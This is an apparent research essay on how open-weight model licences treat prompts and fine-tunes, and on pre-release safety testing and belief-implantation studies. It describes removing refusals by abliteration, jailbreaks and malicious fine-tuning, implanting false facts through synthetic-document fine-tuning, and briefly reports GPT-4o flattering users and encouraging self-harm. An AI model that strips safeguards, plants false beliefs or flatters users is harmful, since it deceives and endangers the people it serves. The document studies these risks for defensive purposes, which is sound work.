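Meta's naming rule covers more models than the other two definitions because it has no condition about purpose. The spam filter would need a name beginning with "Llama", but its maker would have few other duties. Under the Gemma and OpenRAIL-M terms, anyone who distributes a derivative must include the original's use restrictions in any agreement that governs it, give recipients a copy of the original licence and mark any modified files. Google's restrictions therefore apply to everyone who receives a chatbot trained on Gemma's answers, while a chatbot trained on Llama's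 answers only needs the required name.

The licences also differ in what a licensee must delete after a breach. If Google terminates the agreement, the licensee must delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives, including the chatbot trained on Gemma's answers. Meta requires the licensee to delete only the "Llama Materials", meaning Meta's own model and documentation and any portion of them. A fine-tuned copy of Llama probably contains such a portion, but a separate model trained on Llama's outputs doesn't.

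### Prompts and acceptable-use policies

None of these three licences mentions prompts in its rules on derivatives, but that doesn't prove a prompt can never be one. Neither BigScience nor Google defines "works based on" the model, so a lawyer could argue that the phrase covers a long prompt written specifically for Gemma. The argument looks weak because the prompt contains nothing from the model, but the licence wording doesn't rule it out.

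Meta's FAQ counts both a generative AI tool built using Llama 3.1 and an existing service with new features built using Llama 3.2 as derivative works. Neither example mentions fine-tuning. Going by these examples, a chatbot that consists of an unmodified Llama model and a system prompt could be a derivative work, even if the prompt alone is not.

Many of the duties also apply to unmodified copies. Google's definition of distribution includes offering a model as a hosted service. Suppose one company hosts an older Gemma model with a system prompt and another hosts a fine-tuned version. Both must include Google's use restrictions in their customer agreements and supply a copy of the terms. The second company's only extra duty is to mark the files it modified.

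The gap is wider when people share only their customisation. Someone who uploads an adapter for an older Gemma model is probably distributing a modification, or at least a work based on Gemma, and must pass on the use restrictions. Posting a system prompt on a forum carries no express duty to pass on anything. But in practice, recipients of either need a copy of Gemma, and anyone who uses Gemma accepts the same restrictions.

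Those restrictions apply however someone produces the behaviour. OpenRAIL-M has 13 of them, including bans on giving medical advice and on publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Someone who prompts the model to act as a doctor breaches the ban on medical advice, and so does someone who uses a version fine-tuned on medical conversations to do the same. The licence also lists fine-tuning as a form of use, alongside running and evaluating the model, so fine-tuning is both a use of the original and a way of making a derivative.

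Google and Meta also prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, and neither company's policy distinguishes between prompting and training. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, which could apply to both a jailbreak prompt and a fine-tune that removes refusals. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to override safety filters or to "intentionally drive" the model to break the policy.

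Meta's policy denies companies based in the EU and individuals domiciled there any rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They may use someone else's product that contains such a model, but they may not prompt or fine-tune their own copy.

### Permissive licences

Newer models increasingly come with standard open-source licences that don't list prohibited uses. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, was the first Gemma under Apache 2.0, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). Google wanted to let developers build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". OpenAI also chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and added a usage policy, but its *Usage Policy* for the smaller model only requires users to comply with applicable law.

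Even Meta used Apache 2.0 when it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, called the model's licensing "markedly different from Llama" (quoted in Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026).

Apache 2.0 is a software licence from 2004. It defines a derivative work as an original work of authorship based on the licensed one. Anyone who redistributes the original or a derivative must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark changed files. The licence doesn't mention prompts, model outputs or training. It would cover a model trained on the original's outputs only if that model were legally "based on" the original.

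The MIT licence doesn't define derivatives. It requires only that the copyright and permission notices stay in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. A fine-tuned model is probably such a copy. An unmerged adapter contains none of the original weights, so its maker may not have to include the notices.

These licences remove most of the legal difference between a prompt and a fine-tune. Under the older Gemma terms, a fine-tuner who shared a model had to bind each recipient to Google's restrictions. Someone who shares a fine-tune of Gemma 4 only has to include the required notices, and only the law limits what fine-tuners and prompt writers can use the model for. A company could train Gemma 4 to give medical advice and distribute the result without breaching the licence.

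However, Google's older restrictions should still apply to the variants of Gemma models that predate Gemma 4. Google counted more than 100,000 of them when it announced Gemma 4.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has instead added restrictions to its licences. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which requires a commercial product that uses the model or a derivative to prominently display "Kimi K2" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for Kimi K3 is no longer called "modified MIT" and adds a restriction on large hosting businesses.

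The new restriction treats prompting and fine-tuning alike. Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over "the inputs, parameters, or training data". If a company offering this service and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives.

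Whether a large company needs an agreement for K3 depends on how much control its customers get, not on whether the company changed the weights. It would need one to let customers write their own prompts for K3 through an API, just as it would to let them fine-tune the model. It would not need one to build K3 into a travel-booking feature with a fixed system prompt, even if it had fine-tuned K3 for that feature.

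### One prompt, 50,000 answers and a second model

Suppose an insurer downloads a model and writes a system prompt telling it to explain policies in plain language. The insurer generates 50,000 answers with that prompt and trains a second model on them, so that the second model gives similar answers without the prompt. The insurer trained the second model's starting weights itself, so none of the first model's weights are in it. The insurer then releases the second model.

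| Licence | Running the prompt | The 50,000 answers | The second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | A use, subject to the restrictions | Not listed as derivatives; the insurer is accountable for them | A derivative once trained; restrictions pass on at release |
| Gemma terms | A use, subject to the restrictions | Expressly not derivatives | A derivative once trained; restrictions pass on at release |
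| Llama 4 | A use, subject to the restrictions | No naming duty yet | Apparently not a derivative; needs a "Llama" name at release |
| Apache 2.0 | No restrictions on purpose | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; depends on whether it is "based on" the original |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | No restrictions on purpose | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; display duty for large products if it is a derivative |
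| Kimi K3 | Must comply with the law | Not listed as derivatives | Not mentioned; display duty for large products if it is a derivative |

In this example, only OpenRAIL-M and the Gemma terms clearly treat anything as a derivative, and only starting with the training of the second model. Neither text gives the prompt a legal status of its own, although it shaped every answer in the training data.

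If the insurer instead trains a second copy of the same model, the result is a modified version of the original, and it hardly matters where the answers came from. Developers use this method, called context distillation, to store a prompt's effect in the weights. The insurer's assistant might behave almost identically before and after, but a recipient of the new weights would get a modified model and any notices, names or restrictions the licence attaches to it, none of which would have come with the prompt alone.

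It is also unclear whether a rule about training on outputs would hold up in court. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant argues that such a rule works better under contract law than under copyright law. The insurer accepted the model's terms when it downloaded the model, so it could be bound by them even if nobody owns copyright in the answers. But if the insurer published the 50,000 answers, a stranger could train a model on them without having agreed to those terms.

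Another participant objects that a licence for graphics software would not count as open source if it set conditions on the images people made with it. The reply is that a rule about trained models is much narrower, since it applies only to a new model that depends on the old one, not to ordinary outputs. Participants had not settled whether such a rule fits the Open Source Definition, the initiative's standard for licences.

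### Enforcement

A licensor can act on a breach only if it learns of it, and it can't monitor downloaded copies. The Gemma and OpenRAIL-M terms give the licensor a right to restrict misuse remotely, but don't specify how this would work on a copy on a private computer.

Developers have also published little about enforcement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, describes the center's 2023 review of ten leading developers' policies. All ten disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. These figures are now old, and they don't show how often anyone broke the rules.

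Outsiders sometimes discover an undisclosed derivative. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer intercepted traffic from Cursor's software and found the base model's identifier, VentureBeat reported. Cursor then confirmed that it had used Kimi. One of its executives said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

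If that figure is right, Cursor used about three times the base model's compute, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers. None of the licences discussed here sets an amount of further training after which a derivative becomes an independent model.

It isn't clear that Cursor broke any terms. If K2.5 had the same display rule as K2 and Cursor earned more than $20 million a month, the public licence would have required it to display the model's name. But TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* reports that Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and confirmed an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor may have had separate terms.

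The developer could identify Composer 2 because a label still pointed to Kimi. Models trained only on another model's answers may have no such label. The forum participant who favoured contracts thought proving their origin would be so expensive that the rule might deter few people.

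## How developers allow for fine-tuning before they release weights

A developer can't monitor downloaded copies of its model, so its last real chance to limit harm comes before it publishes the weights. It has to decide then whether to test the version it is about to publish or the most dangerous version that somebody else could make from it.

### Hosted safeguards and published weights

The developer of a hosted model can count its safeguards as a reason to release it. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cites the model's layered protections, including its refusals of hazardous chemistry and biology requests, as grounds for releasing it within the company's own assistant. If such safeguards prove weak, the company can strengthen them or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered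 users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI cannot recall and that people were then downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out any filter that is separate from it. Refusals are trained into the weights, but they don't permanently limit what the model can do, because further training can remove them and the knowledge needed to answer is still in the weights.

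A model's refusals can be removed without training. One method, abliteration, finds and cancels the patterns in the weights that the model uses to recognise harmful requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, on hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety as released and about 3 after abliteration, which takes minutes for a small model. The score measures whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it, so it doesn't show how dangerous the model is without refusals.

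Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A company that tests only whether its fine-tuned model still does its intended task may not notice the change.

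Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to teams with resources comparable to the developer's own. A well-resourced team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model, so less skilled users don't have to remove them themselves. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

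Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one. An evaluator can judge a hosted model with its system prompt, refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, the evaluator has to estimate the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. The difference is smaller when a hosted service lets customers fine-tune, since they may override its refusals too, but the host still controls the fine-tuned model.

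### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to produce the most dangerous version of the model itself by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used it because earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that an attacker has retrained. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test like this before release.

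OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers played the attacker by training the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

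The study covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging severe risks. The researchers left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the framework's High level there and they didn't expect a little more training to close the gap. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

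They first trained a version of the model that almost never refused requests and found that it could keep its general capabilities. For biology, they added specialist training data and more practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software.

The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both biology and cybersecurity. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. They also compared the biology results with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't fine-tune these models, but they used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past refusals.

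| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
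| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

On the long-answer biology test, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused every question. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A developer that tested only the released model would have recorded a perfect safety result and missed that the model could outscore experts once fine-tuned.

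Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool, which anyone can connect to a model without changing its weights. Even with extra training aimed at lab protocols, the model still scored below the expert baseline for finding errors in them.

Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity, and the small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. The researchers had no refusals to remove because the original model had never refused these tasks. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Training on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps each added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated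 that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. On average, the fine-tuned version performed below o3, which was below the High capability level. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not advance the frontier much.

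### What the test couldn't settle

A malicious fine-tune shows only what one team achieved, so it may understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small datasets, with no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-funded group could overcome all of these limits. But few attackers have OpenAI's training methods, and the researchers thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data.

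Later methods are harder to allow for. The estimate for gpt-oss covered the methods of August 2025, but the release was permanent, so copies will still exist when someone invents better tools or a better way to train the model.

The comparison with o3 is also out of date. When OpenAI published the study, it was already treating a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. The finding that a fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of o3 therefore doesn't show how capable the open-weight models of 2026 are, and they need their own tests.

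The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably overstated its lead. This makes their claim of a small marginal risk more credible. But marginal risk is a poor basis for a long series of release decisions. If developers release each new model because it is only three points better than the best existing one at some dangerous skill, then after ten releases the public has a model that is 30 points better, though no developer approved an increase that large. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

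### What rules and frameworks ask testers to try

Tse and colleagues wrote their voluntary framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They state that tests that prompt a model and grade its outputs can only show a lower bound on its worst behaviour, so developers should treat tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release.

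The framework lists other changes that a tester should consider besides fine-tuning: steering, direct edits to the weights, pruning, quantisation, distillation, merging and the insertion of backdoors. Abliteration is a direct edit, not a form of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights, and developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in training data, methods, tools or the form of release. They would set lighter requirements for models well below the frontier.

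OpenAI's simulated tampering experiment gave a higher minimum estimate of what an attacker could extract than prompting would have, but it couldn't rule out a more successful attack. The claim that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound therefore seems too strong.

According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice, which supplements the AI Act, requires providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate them and run adversarial tests. "Adversarial testing" can mean writing hostile prompts or retraining the model, so the phrase doesn't settle whether prompting is enough. The choice of method matters because people whose fine-tunes fall below the EU's compute threshold for modifiers have no duty to test the result, so the original developer's test may be the only one. Williams and colleagues doubt that original developers can predict the risks of every possible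 modification, which is a reason to test for the worst plausible ones.

Meta took a less demanding approach with its open-weight model Muse Glimmer. According to the model card in Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's safety framework didn't strictly apply because the model is generally less capable than the hosted Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, cyber risk and loss of control. It tested the model for chemical and biological risk, but inferred the cyber and loss-of-control ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings.

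The card mentions no test of a fine-tuned version, although Meta published the full-precision weights for research and fine-tuning. It refers readers to the safety report on Muse Spark for details of its methods. It gives scores on six biology and chemistry benchmarks, which Meta describes as roughly in line with those of similar-sized models and below those of larger open-weight ones. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0%, Gemma 4 31B 43.5% and the much larger Kimi K3 48.0%. Human experts average 22% on the original version of that test, according to Wallace and colleagues.

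Inferring Muse Glimmer's cyber risk from Muse Spark's would be reasonable only if Muse Spark's rating measured its capabilities without safeguards, because anyone can run Muse Glimmer without the hosted service's safeguards. Even then, outsiders can train Muse Glimmer on attack data, but they can't train Muse Spark's weights without Meta's help. The gpt-oss results suggest that such training might add little cybersecurity capability, but that was one model, and a weaker one may have more room to improve.

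Muse Glimmer's card is fairly typical. Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of the ten most-downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025. OpenAI was the only developer to report tests under tampering. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned training designed to resist tampering. The survey covers only what developers disclosed, and they may do things they don't report.

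Z.AI, like some other developers, reported none of these measures for GLM-4.5. In 2026, citing the risk of misuse, it released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also favours staged releases, along with support for defenders.

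A staged release lets a developer learn from real use while it can still change its plans. If early users can only send prompts, the developer learns less about fine-tuning than it would by offering a fine-tuning API at an intermediate stage. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering an API for this purpose may not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see the misuse that would follow a full release.

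Tse and colleagues propose that developers choose between three outcomes based on test results. If the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and likely modifications, including uncensored versions, the developer releases the weights. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures, the developer restricts or stages access. If the model crosses a red line, for example in biological or cyber risk, the developer suspends the release.

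### Training data and resistance to fine-tuning

Developers have tried two main ways to make dangerous capabilities hard to restore through fine-tuning. One is to keep hazardous material out of the original training data, and the other is to train the finished model to forget that material or resist relearning it.

Filtering the training data has worked better so far. In a 2025 study, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that their model was more than ten times as resistant to learning biological-threat capabilities through fine-tuning as models with defences added after training. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

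OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text in several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been reduced in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology once neither model refused requests, but it didn't.

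Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, because attackers might gain little by adding back the missing biology text if its absence made so little difference. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. If a developer removes only half of a dataset, the model can still learn from the rest, which could explain the different results. But gpt-oss and o4-mini also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

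Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues find it most promising for whole technical fields. It is less effective against tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests, which a model can easily relearn. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it isn't clear that a developer could remove one use without the other.

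Filtering the training data is the defence that has held up best against fine-tuning, but a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their model could answer questions about biological threats when they supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. The user still has to find the right document, and a model that knows nothing about a field may be worse at searching for one, as a person with no knowledge of the field would be. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

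Defences added after training have mostly failed sooner. Researchers who propose them often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored knowledge that the model was trained to forget, which suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than lost.

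Several hundred steps of fine-tuning take very little computation. At 32 examples per step, the 20,000-example fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model described earlier would take 625 steps, or about 20 minutes on one processor. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle than the computation, but they are uncertain about this too.

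*A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable. The defender can therefore succeed either by preventing compliance or by making sure that a model trained to comply loses its usefulness. The attacker chooses the data, the training method and when to stop, so a defence that holds for 500 steps may still fail under longer training.

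Some researchers narrow the problem by limiting what the attacker can change. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a release in which most weights stay open but the developer protects a small safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The threat model excludes attackers who bypass, replace or retrain that part, on the grounds that doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may deter a hobbyist, but it is less likely to deter the attacker OpenAI imagined, who has millions of dollars to spend.

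A more radical option is to leave the dangerous capability out of the release. Some researchers have tried to confine selected capabilities to separate modules during the original training, so that a developer could withhold those modules and release the rest of the model. According to Tse and colleagues, the researchers have shown this only at small scale.

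## What makes a behaviour deep, and how depth is measured

Tests that fine-tune a model before release show how dangerous it could become, but not whether training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. If it does, that could be a separate reason for stricter rules on weight changes.

Suppose two people download the same model and want it to tell users that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. One states the false temperature in a system prompt. The other trains a copy of the model on thousands of documents that take 450°F for granted. When a user asks for the right temperature, both copies may answer 450°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three kinds of test for how deep such a change goes:

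- Generalisation: the model uses 450°F in tasks several inferences away, such as estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens.
- Robustness: the model keeps to 450°F when someone argues with it or tells it to ignore what it was taught.
- Internal resemblance: the model's activations for the false claim look like its activations for true claims from its original training.

A model can pass one kind of test and fail another, so depth isn't a single score. The tests measure what the model does with a claim and how it represents that claim internally, whether or not it has beliefs in the human sense.

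### Strength, persistence and capability

Strength is how often a behaviour appears under ordinary conditions. The prompted copy might answer 450°F to 98 of 100 plain questions and the trained copy to 90. Yet the prompted copy could change its answer more easily when a user objects.

Persistence is whether the behaviour remains after someone deletes the prompt. The prompted copy goes back to 350°F when this happens. This matters in practice, but it can't count as evidence that fine-tuning produces deeper behaviour, because the trained copy has no prompt to delete and so always passes. A fair test of depth leaves the system prompt in place throughout.

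Capability is what a model can do, and a deep change can leave it the same. For example, a model that firmly holds that cakes bake at 450°F has gained no skill. Conversely, someone could teach a model a new programming language without affecting its personality or its views on baking.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, treat 24 false claims as true. They implanted the claims, which ranged from minor news events to laws of physics, one at a time. They expanded each claim into several paragraphs about a world in which it was true. For example, one set of paragraphs described an invented theory that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, including a researcher, a hedge fund and a study of 14 million trades.

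They compared three methods:

- Prompting: Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds.
- Model editing: a technique called AlphaEdit changed the weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. The researchers broke each description into many single-sentence edits.
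- Synthetic document fine-tuning: a language model wrote 40,000 documents that presupposed the claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, totalled about 20 million, and cost roughly $80 to generate. A fine-tune of that size is far below the EU's one-third threshold.

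### Generalisation

For the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on temperature-related safety in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate can reveal the false belief because hotter ovens may wear out at a different rate. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

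Prompting and synthetic document fine-tuning both did well on these tests, except with the most implausible claims. When asked to estimate tuition revenue from finance programmes, the prompted and trained models both included the invented Fibonacci theory in their answers. In Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, both also gave answers consistent with their false claims, although the training documents were all in English.

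Model editing did badly. An edited model often picked up one aspect of a claim but not the rest, and in the tuition example it didn't use the theory at all. So changing the weights is not enough to make a behaviour general, nor is it always necessary, since a prompt can also do this.

Varied training data seems to matter a great deal in fine-tuning. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A developer who tested the cake model only by asking for the baking temperature would have missed the difference.

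### Robustness

Prompting and fine-tuning differed much more when the researchers challenged the false claim. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Fine-tuned models usually stood by the claim, while prompted models often abandoned it.

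For example, one false claim was that in August 2022 Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. Voters had rejected it. After the warning about fine-tuning, the trained model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers had given the prompted model the false account, but it answered that voters had defeated the amendment.

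Making a trained model reason for longer didn't help it recover the truth. The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and used four methods to extend its reasoning. None consistently reduced its belief in the claims. It switched between the false claim and the truth partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. On the cake claim, it noted that 350°F was common advice, considered both temperatures and still chose 450°F.

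A model might pass some of these tests by pretending. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it dropped moderately plausible claims much more readily than a trained model did. This suggests that the trained models weren't just pretending.

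Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, adapted these tests to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained a separate copy on each of 25 false facts and also gave the facts to the original model in a short tag in its system prompt. In one test, a user asks the model to reconsider because reliable sources disagree, then claims to have checked and tells it to correct itself. The trained copies stuck to the false fact more often than the prompted model did.

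Their score for this test mixes robustness with strength, because they divide by all conversations and not only by those in which the model asserted the fact at first. The following invented figures show how this could create a gap between two equally robust models:

```
                              prompted   trained
conversations                    200       200
asserts the fact at first        100       180
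still asserts it at the end       50        90
score over all conversations     25%       45%
share of first claims kept       50%       50%
```

Slocum and colleagues give better evidence on this point because they compare the same models with and without a challenge. Telling the models to doubt their training lowered belief only slightly in the trained models but substantially in the prompted ones.

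### Resemblance inside the network

Researchers can look for internal resemblance with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. The cake claim would pass if the probe labelled 450°F true and 350°F false. Both prompted and trained claims usually passed, except the most implausible ones.

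In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, to find out whether any consistent internal difference separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected the falsehoods implanted by prompting and editing, and missed only the most plausible of those implanted by fine-tuning.

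An internal difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The probes seem to have relied partly on how ordinary a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages. The researchers controlled for some of these effects by also implanting true facts.

Prompting did worse on a different internal test. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were much more common when the original model's prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In a model trained on the false fact, they were about as rare as when it recalled true facts.

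This doesn't necessarily contradict the ordinary probes' result. Sutradhar and Roger stated each fact briefly to an 8-billion-parameter model, while Slocum and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model the best of 20 persuasive prompts. In the lens test, the original model also processed answers written by another model, because it would rarely have given those answers itself. However, the results were similar when it processed only the prompt.

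Across all three kinds of test, the results from Slocum and colleagues look like this:

| Test | System prompt | Model editing | Synthetic document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, implications and estimates | Usually uses the false claim | Usually does not | Usually uses the false claim |
| Instruction to doubt its training | Belief falls substantially | Fails | Belief falls slightly |
| Critique of a text with the false claim | Often finds the error | Fails | Usually misses the error |
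| Four-turn debate | Often gives up the claim | Fails | Usually keeps the claim |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually looks true | Poor | Usually looks true |
| Harder probe | Detected as false | Detected as false | The most plausible claims look true |

### Where fine-tuning also failed

Fine-tuning worked best for claims that the model could easily have accepted anyway. Slocum and colleagues divided the claims into four classes by plausibility:

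| Class | Example | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Robust; the harder probe missed all of them |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Robust; the harder probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly robust; the harder probe detected them |
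| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile; the harder probe detected them |

The probability that the original model gave to a false answer explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The original model already favoured many of the false answers about recent events, so the results for those events are less impressive than they look. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the false versions in which these events never happened seemed more plausible.

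The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was right, neither prompting nor fine-tuning produced much belief in the egregious claims. Adding one of these claims to a trained model's system prompt weakened the model's belief in it.

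Even plausible trained claims could give way to detailed evidence. In one test, the model appeared to run a web search that returned a full account of the truth. This reduced its belief much more than arguments or instructions to doubt itself did. A user who insists that 450°F is too hot might not change the trained cake model's answer, but a web search that returned a detailed baking guide might.

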